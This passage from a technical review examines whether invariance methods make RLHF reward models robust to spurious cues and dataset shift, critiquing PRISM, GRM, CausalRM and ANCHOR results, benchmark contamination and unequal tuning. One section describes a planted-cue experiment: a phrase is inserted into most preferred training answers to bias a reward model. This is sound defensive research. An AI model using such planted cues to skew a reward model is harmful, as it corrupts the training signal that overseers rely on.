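| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At 80%, the adversarial model beats the base model by 4.6 points. Separate outputs account for 1.9 of those points and the adversary for 2.7, so a comparison with the base model alone would overstate the gain from invariance.

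The adversarial model does worst on the last row, the original HH-RLHF, which is also the row most like an ordinary pool of preference datasets, each collected with its own instructions. When the dataset fully determines the objective, the training data contains no helpfulness ratings of answers to provocative prompts, and the adversary cannot supply them. The method needs some overlap between the datasets but works well with a little. If 10% of the examples are mismatched, the adversarial model gains 5.4 points and the base model only 1.0.

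On matching pairs, the adversarial model trained on the original data reached 68.4%, compared with 67.9% for the multi-head model and 64.1% for the base model. The multi-head architecture accounts for 3.8 of the adversarial model's 4.3-point gain over the base model.

The test pairs come from the same two parts of HH-RLHF as the training pairs, so this experiment also lacks a held-out dataset. The adversarial penalty was fixed at 1.0, so the results may understate what a tuned penalty could do. The experiment also had no reweighted baseline. At 80%, giving the mismatched examples four times the weight would have removed the association between prompt type and objective from the training loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar withheld the prompt type from their models because a developer might not have it, but a developer who pools named datasets would usually have it.

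In a second experiment, they showed that correlated features can harm ordinary training even when neither feature is spurious. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for several qualities, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They chose training pairs in which the two ratings were more or less correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on pairs like those in training, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two qualities conflicted. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs was 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. Invariance would be the wrong solution here because people value both qualities and the reward model needs to weigh them correctly.

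### Penalising named attributes

PRISM, a method from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, makes no use of dataset labels. It measures attributes of each answer and discourages the reward model from relying on them. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o, a language model, rates qualities such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), creativity and helpfulness. The training loss for a pair is

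$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\lambda_1 K)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the $j$-th attribute and $K$ lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the two answers have similar attributes. The correlations are over a batch of training examples.

Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ makes pairs of similar answers count for more in training, because they need a larger score gap to reach the same loss. This is reasonable, since their attributes cannot explain the preference. But $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so the term increases a pair's influence on the reward score by at most a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or about 10%. The correlation penalty probably matters more, but it has the familiar drawback that an attribute may correlate with reward because people value it. Helpfulness is a strange attribute to include, since a good reward model's scores should correlate with it.

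Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on eight preference datasets totaling about 796,000 pairs. UltraFeedback supplies 43% of the pairs, and UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, supplies another 20%. Their main test was RewardBench, which averages accuracy over four categories.

| Reward model, based on Llama-3 8B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
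| GRM | 98.6% | 67.8% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| PRISM | 98.7% | 68.3% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

The paper lists the same four Bradley-Terry category scores in two rows but gives them different totals. The row labelled Bradley-Terry has a total of 83.6%, while the row labelled RLHFlow, after the project that assembled the eight datasets, has 84.7%. The mean of the four scores is 84.7%, so 83.6% must be an error. PRISM's gain over ordinary training is therefore 3.1 points rather than 4.2.

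GRM, which doesn't seek invariance, gets 2.3 of those points, leaving PRISM a lead of 0.8. More than half of that lead comes from the Safety category. Another competitor, SSRM, trains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled data and reaches 86.2%. Ye and colleagues give no error bars because they consider their method deterministic. A second training run with a different data order could still give a different score, so a lead of 0.8 points is hard to interpret. They also used a fixed schedule for the two penalties instead of tuning them.

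The second benchmark, RM-Bench, is better suited to PRISM's purpose because it varies the style of the answers as well as their content. PRISM's reported average is 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. But PRISM's reported scores are inconsistent. A model's average should be the same across RM-Bench's four subjects as across its three difficulty levels, as it is for Skywork's model (70.1%). PRISM's scores average 73.1% across subjects and 71.3% across difficulty levels, so at least one score is probably wrong.

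The hard level of RM-Bench matters most here, because the worse answer has the more attractive style. PRISM scores 46.9% on it, sixth among the 13 models in the table and below URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B at 53.0%. On the easy level, where style favours the better answer, PRISM scores 90.6% and ranks second, 0.1 points behind the top score. A model that had stopped relying on style should rank higher on the hard level than on the easy one.

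The baselines on RM-Bench were also trained on different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same language model as PRISM. Its scores correlated strongly with length on RM-Bench, while PRISM's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were near zero. The accuracy table omits this Bradley-Terry model, which would have been the most informative baseline.

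### A strong baseline that does not seek invariance

GRM's results make it harder to attribute gains on new data to invariance. Yang and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward layer, and train both on the same internal features. The loss is a weighted average of the Bradley-Terry loss and a text-generation loss, which in the most reliable version trains the model to produce the preferred answers. They argue that a new, randomly initialised reward layer distorts useful features early in training, and that continuing to train the model to generate text limits this distortion.

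With 400,000 training pairs and a two-billion-parameter model, GRM raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on pairs like the training data. It also raised accuracy on two datasets absent from training, from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 points on MT-Bench. Averaging three ordinary reward models also improved accuracy, and with 400,000 pairs it slightly beat GRM on MT-Bench, at 73.7%.

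These gains are as large as those of most methods that aim at invariance, and they are also larger on new data than on old. A method that improves more on unseen data may therefore only have preserved more of what the language model had already learned, so the larger gain is not a sign that it removed spurious cues.

However, GRM is not a dependable baseline. In Wu and Choudhury's experiments, training with its text-generation loss did worse than plain training in three of the four settings. The gap was almost ten points with ten labelled examples. An invariance method that beats GRM in one setting may lose to plain training in another, so a fair comparison needs both baselines.

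### Learning which features to ignore

CausalRM, a method published in January 2026, does not require a list of attributes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's representation of an answer into a "causal" part $z_c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z_n$ with 512. The reward score depends only on $z_c$. A second output, the adversary, tries to predict the preference from $z_n$, and gradient reversal makes the representation frustrate it. With $L$ for the Bradley-Terry loss, $g$ for the reward layer and $a$ for the adversary, the core of the objective is

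$$\min_{z,g}\max_{a}\; L\big(g(z_c)\big)-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L\big(a(z_n)\big).$$

Further terms limit how much information each part carries, and ensure that the two parts together can reconstruct the original representation.

It is not obvious why this should remove spurious cues. Length predicts preference in the training data, so the adversary can use it, and the method therefore removes length from $z_n$. Neither of the two terms above keeps length out of $z_c$, where it would affect the reward. Only the limit on information discourages that, and it also restricts sound cues. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal features are recoverable, but the proof assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary and a learned representation that is independent of the environment. Their training procedure has no environment labels and does not enforce that independence.

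These tests nevertheless come closest in this group to a held-out-dataset test. For dialogue, the researchers trained on HH-RLHF and tested on four other datasets. For mathematics, they trained on solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and tested on five other collections. The baselines were a standard Bradley-Terry model; GoalRM, which trains the features to indicate whether an answer is heading towards a good outcome; and InfoRM, which only limits the information in the features.

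| Unseen dataset | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| SHP | 54.2% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 53.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| **Dialogue average** | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Algebra222 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 82.7% | 89.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 60.8% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
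| ASDiv | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| MAWPS | 91.5% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| SVAMP | 88.6% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| **Mathematics average** | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

CausalRM beats the standard model by an average of 2.6 points in both dialogue and mathematics, and scores varied by less than a point across three training runs of each model. But a few datasets account for most of the gain. In dialogue, nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from TruthfulQA, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. On MT-Bench and SHP, which record people's general preferences between answers, the two models score within 0.3 points of each other. In mathematics, over 90% of the improvement comes from Algebra222 and GSM-Hard.

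Yang and colleagues also removed the components one at a time and measured accuracy on the unseen mathematics datasets. Accuracy was 81.5% without the adversary and 81.1% without the information limit on $z_c$, both below the standard model's 83.0%. The adversary therefore helps in practice, despite the theoretical doubt, but only in combination with the other parts.

The gain was much larger when the researchers planted a cue. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. Only one answer would then have the phrase in 68% of pairs, and it would be the preferred answer in 94% of those. They also started from a language model that had already learned to use the phrase. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. On the unseen dialogue datasets, the standard model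 scored 53.9%, InfoRM 57.3% and CausalRM 61.2%. CausalRM's lead over the standard model was therefore 7.3 points, compared with 2.6 without the planted phrase. This fits the text-classification experiments, where invariance methods did best on cues that the experimenters had inserted.

Two methods that target a named attribute, in this case length, gained much less in mathematics. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, reached 83.2% on the unseen datasets. A method that penalizes differences between length groups, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, reached 83.6%, only 0.6 points above the standard model. Of the methods compared, it is the most similar to feature alignment, with length groups as its environments.

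Another test suggests that CausalRM is more sensitive to correctness than the standard model. When the researchers changed only the final answer in a mathematical solution, from correct to wrong, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases and the standard model's in 65.0%. CausalRM's average score also varied much less with length, and both properties are useful in a reward model, whatever their cause.

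CausalRM satisfies the first control because its test datasets were not used in training. However, each model was trained on a single preference dataset, so there was no mixture to reweight, and the results do not show what invariance across sources can achieve. The tuning was also unequal. The other specialised methods used their published settings, while the settings chosen for CausalRM gave close to the highest accuracy in the paper's analysis, which included the five unseen benchmarks.

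### Invariance in the chatbot

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents anchor invariance regularization, which trains a chatbot to respond consistently to the same request in different wordings. The method uses prompts with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions, as a fixed standard for open-ended versions of the same task. Like the group-invariant RLHF of Zheng and colleagues, it acts on the chatbot rather than the reward model.

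They fix the standard because a plain V-REx penalty, as its inventors accept, may equalise losses by making the better one worse. A short calculation shows when this would happen to a reward model. For two equally weighted sources with losses $R_1<R_2$, the objective is $(R_1+R_2)/2+\beta(R_1-R_2)^2/4$, and its derivative with respect to $R_1$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\beta(R_2-R_1)\big].$$

Once $\beta(R_2-R_1)$ exceeds 1, raising $R_1$, the loss on the easier source, lowers the objective. If the losses differ by 0.1, this happens at any $\beta$ above 10. Holding $R_1$ fixed in the penalty prevents this, but the penalty then gives extra weight to the harder source, even if it is harder only because it is noisy.

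### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that trains reward models with IRM or V-REx using whole preference datasets as environments, tests them on datasets left out of training, and tunes every method equally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments could make the causal features easier to identify, but they leave robust reward learning across multiple datasets to future work.

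Ye and colleagues discuss IRM and GroupDRO but set them aside because these methods need labels for the spurious attributes, which are hard to obtain for preference data. That objection applies to environments defined by length or sycophancy, but not to those defined by source, since anyone who pools eight datasets knows which one each pair came from. PRISM's training collection would have been enough to run the comparison.

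Without such a study, the gains above cannot be credited to invariance across preference datasets, because DIAL aligned a labelled domain with its target, the adversarial model used two parts of one dataset, and PRISM and CausalRM did not use source labels. The lack of a study is also not evidence against IRM or V-REx.

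## Do gains survive when a whole preference dataset is held out?

Reward models usually lose accuracy on preference datasets they weren't trained on. In the most thorough recent test, the average loss was about five points and the worst was fourteen. That leaves room for invariance training to help, but it is much less clear whether any method does. Most researchers report a benchmark score instead of holding out each dataset in turn, and with only a handful of held-out datasets, a gain of one or two points could be due to chance.

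### A benchmark is one fixed target

A leave-one-dataset-out test holds out a different dataset in each round, and the spread between rounds shows how much the result depends on which one is held out. RewardBench, on which PRISM gained 3.1 points, is instead a fixed set of pairs with a public leaderboard, so developers can tune to it, knowingly or not. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores and concluded that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss was best, at 93.8% against 93.7% for the runner-up. Filtering the training data further raised their best score to 96.8%. They wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

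The training data may also contain the test prompts. Liu and colleagues searched training prompts for long runs of words that also appear in RewardBench prompts. Preference 700K, a mix from the project that also assembled PRISM's training data, had 15,349 prompts that matched 800 of the benchmark's. The first release of Liu and colleagues' own dataset had 5,402 matching prompts. When they removed most of these and retrained, scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger, so overlap does not seem to have inflated these scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted pairs expressed different preferences from those RewardBench measures. If so, deleting them brought the training data closer to the benchmark.

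Overlap in the models that write and judge the answers is harder to remove. Llama 3 models wrote both answers in 73% of the Skywork collection's 82,000 pairs, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled those pairs. Language models also wrote about 90% of the answers in Preference 700K, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench* (2024), acknowledges that the benchmark mostly lacks human preference data and relies on pairs made semi-automatically and then checked by hand. A high score may partly reflect agreement among language models about what a good answer looks like.

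*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompt contamination by taking about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased questions from real users. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*, but this drop does not measure contamination, because models must now mostly pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that ranks the right answer above each of three wrong ones 93% of the time would rank it above all three only about 80% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

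Some researchers now use RewardBench 2 to test reward models on unfamiliar data. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, trains on MultiPref and relies mainly on RewardBench 2 for this test. That is a reasonable check, but another benchmark can reverse the ranking. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the Qwen-based one by 84.1% to 78.4%. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether the same two models favour the answer whose style suits the request, and the Qwen version led by 70.0% to 68.0%. Results can differ much more between datasets. ArmoRM has 19 separate outputs with labels such as "helpfulness" and "honesty". According to a forum post, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, 17 or 18 of them predict the preferred answer better than chance on RewardBench and HelpSteer2, but only one does on HH-RLHF.

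### When is a dataset really new?

A held-out dataset may still appear in the training data if the training set merges several sources. Preference 700K contains HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and SHP (a collection of Reddit answers), so none of those four can serve as an unseen dataset for a reward model trained on it. Researchers have to separate merged collections into their sources before splitting them, and check test sets for overlap too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists an overlap between UltraFeedback's prompts and TruthfulQA, the dataset that supplied most of CausalRM's gain in dialogue. This overlap does not affect CausalRM, which was trained on HH-RLHF, but TruthfulQA would be a poor choice of unseen dataset for a pool that includes UltraFeedback.

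Text matching finds repeated prompts, but it will not detect that two datasets share answer-writing models or a way of recruiting annotators, and reward models do learn such patterns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets of rated conversations, COMMUNITY and one called PRISM (unrelated to the method of that name). They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, leaving out different users each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability given to the right ranking in runs that trained on the pair, minus the average in runs that did not. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from 84 features of the answers and from information about the users and answer-writing models.

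In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, and which one wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models tended to score answers from certain language models higher, mostly the same ones people preferred. When people rejected an answer from one of those models, the reward models did moderately worse on training pairs and much worse on unseen pairs. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did badly on unseen users with at most a secondary education. Those users did not differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment. The reward models relied on answer length more for unseen pairs than for training pairs, apparently because they had memorised the training pairs that were exceptions to the length pattern.

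A reward model can reasonably favour a good answer-writing model, since its answers are often better. But a random split of PRISM would leave the same 21 answer-writing models on both sides, so the reward model could raise its test score by recognising them. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out particular user groups or answer-writing models. Holding out a whole dataset excludes the answer-writing models seen in training only if its answers come from other models, which can't be assumed because so many collections use Llama and GPT. The study's findings are associations rather than demonstrated causes, and the individual scores are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs.

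### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training models on one dataset and testing them on the other two of the same kind. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's own labels and then labels further data for a larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger models directly on the original labels, which gives the cleanest measure of ordinary transfer. The results below are for helpfulness with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

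| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on the test dataset's own training data does best in every column. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found the same in most cases with HH-RLHF, the Skywork collection and UltraFeedback.

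Across six datasets and two model families, Le and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points when a model was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. Their accuracy table shows a drop of 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. The pattern reversed on one harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the Llama model trained on that dataset's own labels reached 89.3%, while those trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on a dataset called RAIL reached 92.6% and 96.5%. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisy, since a model trained on a small model's labels also beat the one trained on the original labels.

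Length probably explains little of the loss. The longer answer wins in 56–59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets and in 34–43% in the three harmlessness datasets. Because the direction is the same within each group, these transfers could not show much benefit from removing a length bonus. The direction reverses between the groups, so training on helpfulness and holding out a harmlessness dataset would be a much harder test, although it would also change the annotators' objective. Pooling the groups mostly solves the problem without an invariance penalty. With RAIL held out and the other five datasets weighted equally, the longer answer wins 50% of the time and the best overall length bonus is about zero. Similarly, colour became useless in Colored MNIST once training included the reversed domain.

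Accuracy on the training dataset sometimes predicted accuracy on other datasets poorly. Among the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a small model, the one with the lowest accuracy on HelpSteer3 (58.4%) had the highest accuracy on Anthropic Helpful (62.9%). Plain weak-to-strong training scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, keeps the model's internal features close to those of the language model it started from. It adds to the loss

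$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert H_\theta - H_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of each answer, where $H_\theta$ is the final-layer state of the model in training, $H_{\text{ref}}$ that of a frozen copy of the original, and $d$ the number of features. The idea is close to GRM's. Compared with plain weak-to-strong training, ANCHOR raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on unseen datasets, and by 1.1 points on the training dataset. The benefit was thus no larger under a change of dataset than without one.

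The average gain on unseen datasets is also less reliable than it looks. ANCHOR won 17 of the 24 comparisons, with differences from −2.6 to +6.7 points, though a few figures differ by up to 0.9 points between the paper's tables. The largest gain came from the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the setting in which the researchers chose $\lambda$. Without the two transfers from that setting, the average gain falls to 0.6 points. Simpler restraints also improved results in that setting. Early stopping added 2.3 points on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 on UltraFeedback, a penalty on parameter changes added 2.7 and 4.2, and ANCHOR added 6.7 and 3.1.

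These results do not test invariance, because each model was trained on only one dataset, which left no environments to compare. Le and colleagues also did not train on two datasets and test on the third, so the study does not show how much of the 8.4 points ordinary pooling would recover.

### Misleading cues or missing coverage?

A reward model can fail on a new dataset without having learned any spurious cue, simply because its training pairs never taught it the distinctions that matter there. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give this a precise form. For reward models $f$ and $g$ from the class being trained, they define the connectivity of the training data with the test data as

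$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree about the score gaps in the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the score gaps between test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is low if two models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test answers, in which case the training data isn't enough to determine which model is right. The paper's bound on the error in the score gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the typical size of the score gaps, because an error of a given size is less likely to reverse a large gap.

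They tried a variant of the measure on four preference datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each to fit a linear score to fixed Llama features. They always tested on UltraFeedback, relabeled by a Skywork reward model.

| Trained on | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
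| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Training on another dataset led to losses of 3.8 to 8.2 points, similar to those in Le and colleagues' helpfulness tests. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weak results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to low connectivity, since both focus on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of its connectivity. Labelling differences could also matter, because the Skywork model's judgments may match UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels more often than HH-RLHF's human labels.

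If coverage is the problem, an invariance penalty won't help, because it discards information and adds none. Pooling does help, because the numerator for a mixture of datasets is the weighted average of their separate numerators. The mixture's connectivity therefore can't be lower than the weighted average of the separate connectivities, and it can be higher than any of them when the datasets cover different distinctions. The guarantee on accuracy assumes that one true score underlies all the data, so it doesn't cover labelling shift.

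### An early test on held-out domains

Jia (2024) came close to the required design in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*. With Amazon reviews from four product domains, Jia trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. Jia also divided 18 subject areas of SHP into six groups and held out one group at a time.

The method is meta-learning, which optimizes for performance after a later round of training. In an inner loop, a chatbot learns from example answers in one domain, each weighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ. An outer loop adjusts the reward model so that the chatbot assigns higher probability to preferred answers than to rejected ones. For a new domain, the reward model stays fixed and guides a new chatbot. Jia reports accuracies of 0.86 on the held-out Amazon domains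 and 0.75 on the held-out SHP groups, both higher than any baseline.

These accuracies are the share of pairs in which the tuned chatbot gives the preferred answer the higher probability per token, not reward-model accuracies in the usual sense. The chatbot has already trained on example answers from the test domain, so the result is evidence about domain adaptation. The held-out domains also all come from datasets seen in training. Reddit votes decide the preference in every SHP area, and GPT-4 wrote all the Amazon pairs, so neither the type of annotator nor the labelling procedure is new.

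The baselines were sensible and included supervised fine-tuning alone, direct preference optimization (which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all the training domains together. The version of the last one that also used example answers from the test domain is the closest to a pooled baseline. GPT-4 preferred that version's answers to the human-preferred ones in 60% of cases on average across the 18 SHP areas, compared with 67% for Jia's method. Jia's method was ahead in all six groups, by 3.5 to 10.7 points.

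That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but unequal tuning could still explain the gains. Jia reports searching over four learning rates, five values of $\beta$ and four inner-loop lengths, all hyperparameters specific to the new method. The other hyperparameters largely follow earlier work, and the paper describes no comparable search for the baselines. It is also unclear whether the evaluation sets used to select the final reward model came from the training domains or from the test domains, in which case this was oracle selection.

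### How much can five datasets show?

Suppose a researcher runs a sound experiment with five preference datasets, and the differences in score between an invariance method and pooled training are +3, +1, 0, −1 and +2 points on the five held-out sets. The mean gain is 1.0 point. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the standard error of the mean is $1.58/\sqrt{5}=0.71$. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about −1.0 to +3.0, which is compatible with either a useful improvement or a small loss.

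If the differences reflect real variation between datasets, adding datasets would help much more than adding test pairs to each one. With the same mean and spread, it would take 13 datasets before the interval excluded zero. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the five results as independent, although any two of the five training pools share three of their four datasets. It also treats the datasets as random draws from the sources a reward model might be applied to, but public collections that share prompts, answer-writing models and judges are probably more alike than random draws would be.

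ANCHOR's average difference on each of the six test datasets ranges from −0.1 to +2.4 points, and the 95% interval for the mean across datasets is −0.3 to +2.1. CausalRM's average gain on four unseen dialogue datasets is 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of −3.2 to +8.5. Both intervals include zero. CausalRM's scores vary little between training runs, but this only shows that another run would score similarly on the same four datasets, not how it would score on a fifth.

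## How much of a reported gain could unequal tuning explain?

Unequal tuning could easily produce a one-point lead, and sometimes a much larger one. In image classification, one specialised method's lead over pooled training shrank from nearly four points to less than half a point when researchers improved the baseline. Holding out more datasets does not solve the problem, because a better-tuned model tends to score higher on all of them. No published study appears to have retuned both sides of a comparison between invariant and pooled reward models, so estimates have to come from calculation and related experiments.

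### How tuning becomes unequal

Researchers may tune their own method and leave the baseline on its default settings, as may have happened in Jia's meta-learning experiments. *HelpSteer2* (2024) has a milder form of this problem, in a comparison of datasets rather than methods. It tried five learning rates for a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on its new dataset, then used the same settings for models trained on HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The best learning rate may differ between datasets, so some of the new dataset's advantage could come from the tuning.

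Baseline scores may also come from models with different training data, as in Ye and colleagues' RM-Bench comparison. Oracle selection of the penalty strength helps most when a method is sensitive to it. In DomainBed, IRM's average was 3.2 points higher with oracle selection than with training-domain validation, and pooled training's was 1.9 points higher.

### The luck of the search

Two training runs with identical settings usually score differently, because the random seed changes the order of the data and the initial values of any new layers. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the best score will therefore see an improvement even if all the settings are equally good. If the scores of $n$ such runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

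$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i s_i] = \mu + c_n\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose the standard deviation of scores across runs is 0.8 points. A researcher who runs a new method 20 times, picks the best run on the test set and runs the baseline once should expect a lead of about 1.5 points from luck alone. If the baseline also gets the best of five runs, the expected lead falls to 0.6 points. With 20 runs each, the expected lead is zero, but the difference between the two best scores still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

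Choosing the run on separate validation data reduces the effect. If validation and test scores correlate at 0.5 across runs, the run with the best validation score out of 20 should beat a single run by 0.75 points on the test. The chosen model's advantage is real, but it comes from the number of runs, not the method.

A standard deviation of 0.8 is plausible for reward models, though there is little direct evidence. CausalRM's scores varied by less than a point over three runs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that when ten reward models trained under identical conditions scored the same RewardBench answer, their scores typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. This spread doesn't translate directly into accuracy, which depends only on how the answers rank.

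Results also vary between runs in other kinds of language-model training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with only the seed changed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the sampling of test questions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies a standard calculation of how many runs each method needs before a true difference $\Delta$ is likely to show up:

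$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting the difference, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. With the usual $\alpha$ of 5% and $1-\beta$ of 80%, the formula gives about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs per method. In that guide's experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points, so detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method and detecting a two-point gain takes about 99. With a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a one-point gain takes about ten runs per method.

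### A better-tuned baseline for images

Tuning can also make a method genuinely better. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, asked how far they could improve pooled training on DomainBed's five datasets of real images. They kept DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and changed other parts of the training:

- **Batch normalisation:** the layers that rescale features keep adapting during fine-tuning.
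- **Weight averaging:** the final network uses the average of the weights over the course of training.
- **Full data:** once the validation set has served to choose the training length, the network trains again on all the data, including that set.
- **Warm start:** the new classification layer trains alone at first, so that its random initial values do not disturb the pretrained features.
- **Automatic length:** training continues until validation accuracy stops improving, up to four times DomainBed's limit.
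- **Stronger starting weights:** the network starts from AugMix, a version pretrained to give consistent answers on altered images.

The table gives the average accuracy as each change was added, and the points lost when only that change was removed from the full recipe.

| Change | Accuracy after adding it | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training with adapting batch normalisation | 63.7% | 0.6 |
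| Weight averaging | 66.0% | 3.0 |
| Full data | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| Warm start | 67.3% | 0.2 |
| Automatic length | 67.6% | 0.5 |
| Stronger starting weights | 68.9% | 1.3 |

The full recipe scored 68.9%, which is 4.7 points above ordinary pooled training and 0.8 points above the best earlier specialised method. None of the recipe's changes penalises cues that vary between domains.

Their collected results also help separate the effect of invariance from that of tuning. CORAL, the feature-alignment method, scored 64.5%, only 0.3 points above pooled training. SWAD, an earlier form of weight averaging, raised pooled training to 66.9% and CORAL to 67.3%. A paper comparing CORAL plus SWAD with plain pooled training could have reported a gain of 3.1 points, even though SWAD alone accounts for 2.7 of them.

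Specialised methods also added less to ERM++, the stronger baseline. DIWA, which averages the weights of many networks, beat ordinary pooled training by 3.8 points but added only 0.4 points to ERM++. The smaller gain is unsurprising because ERM++ already averages weights.

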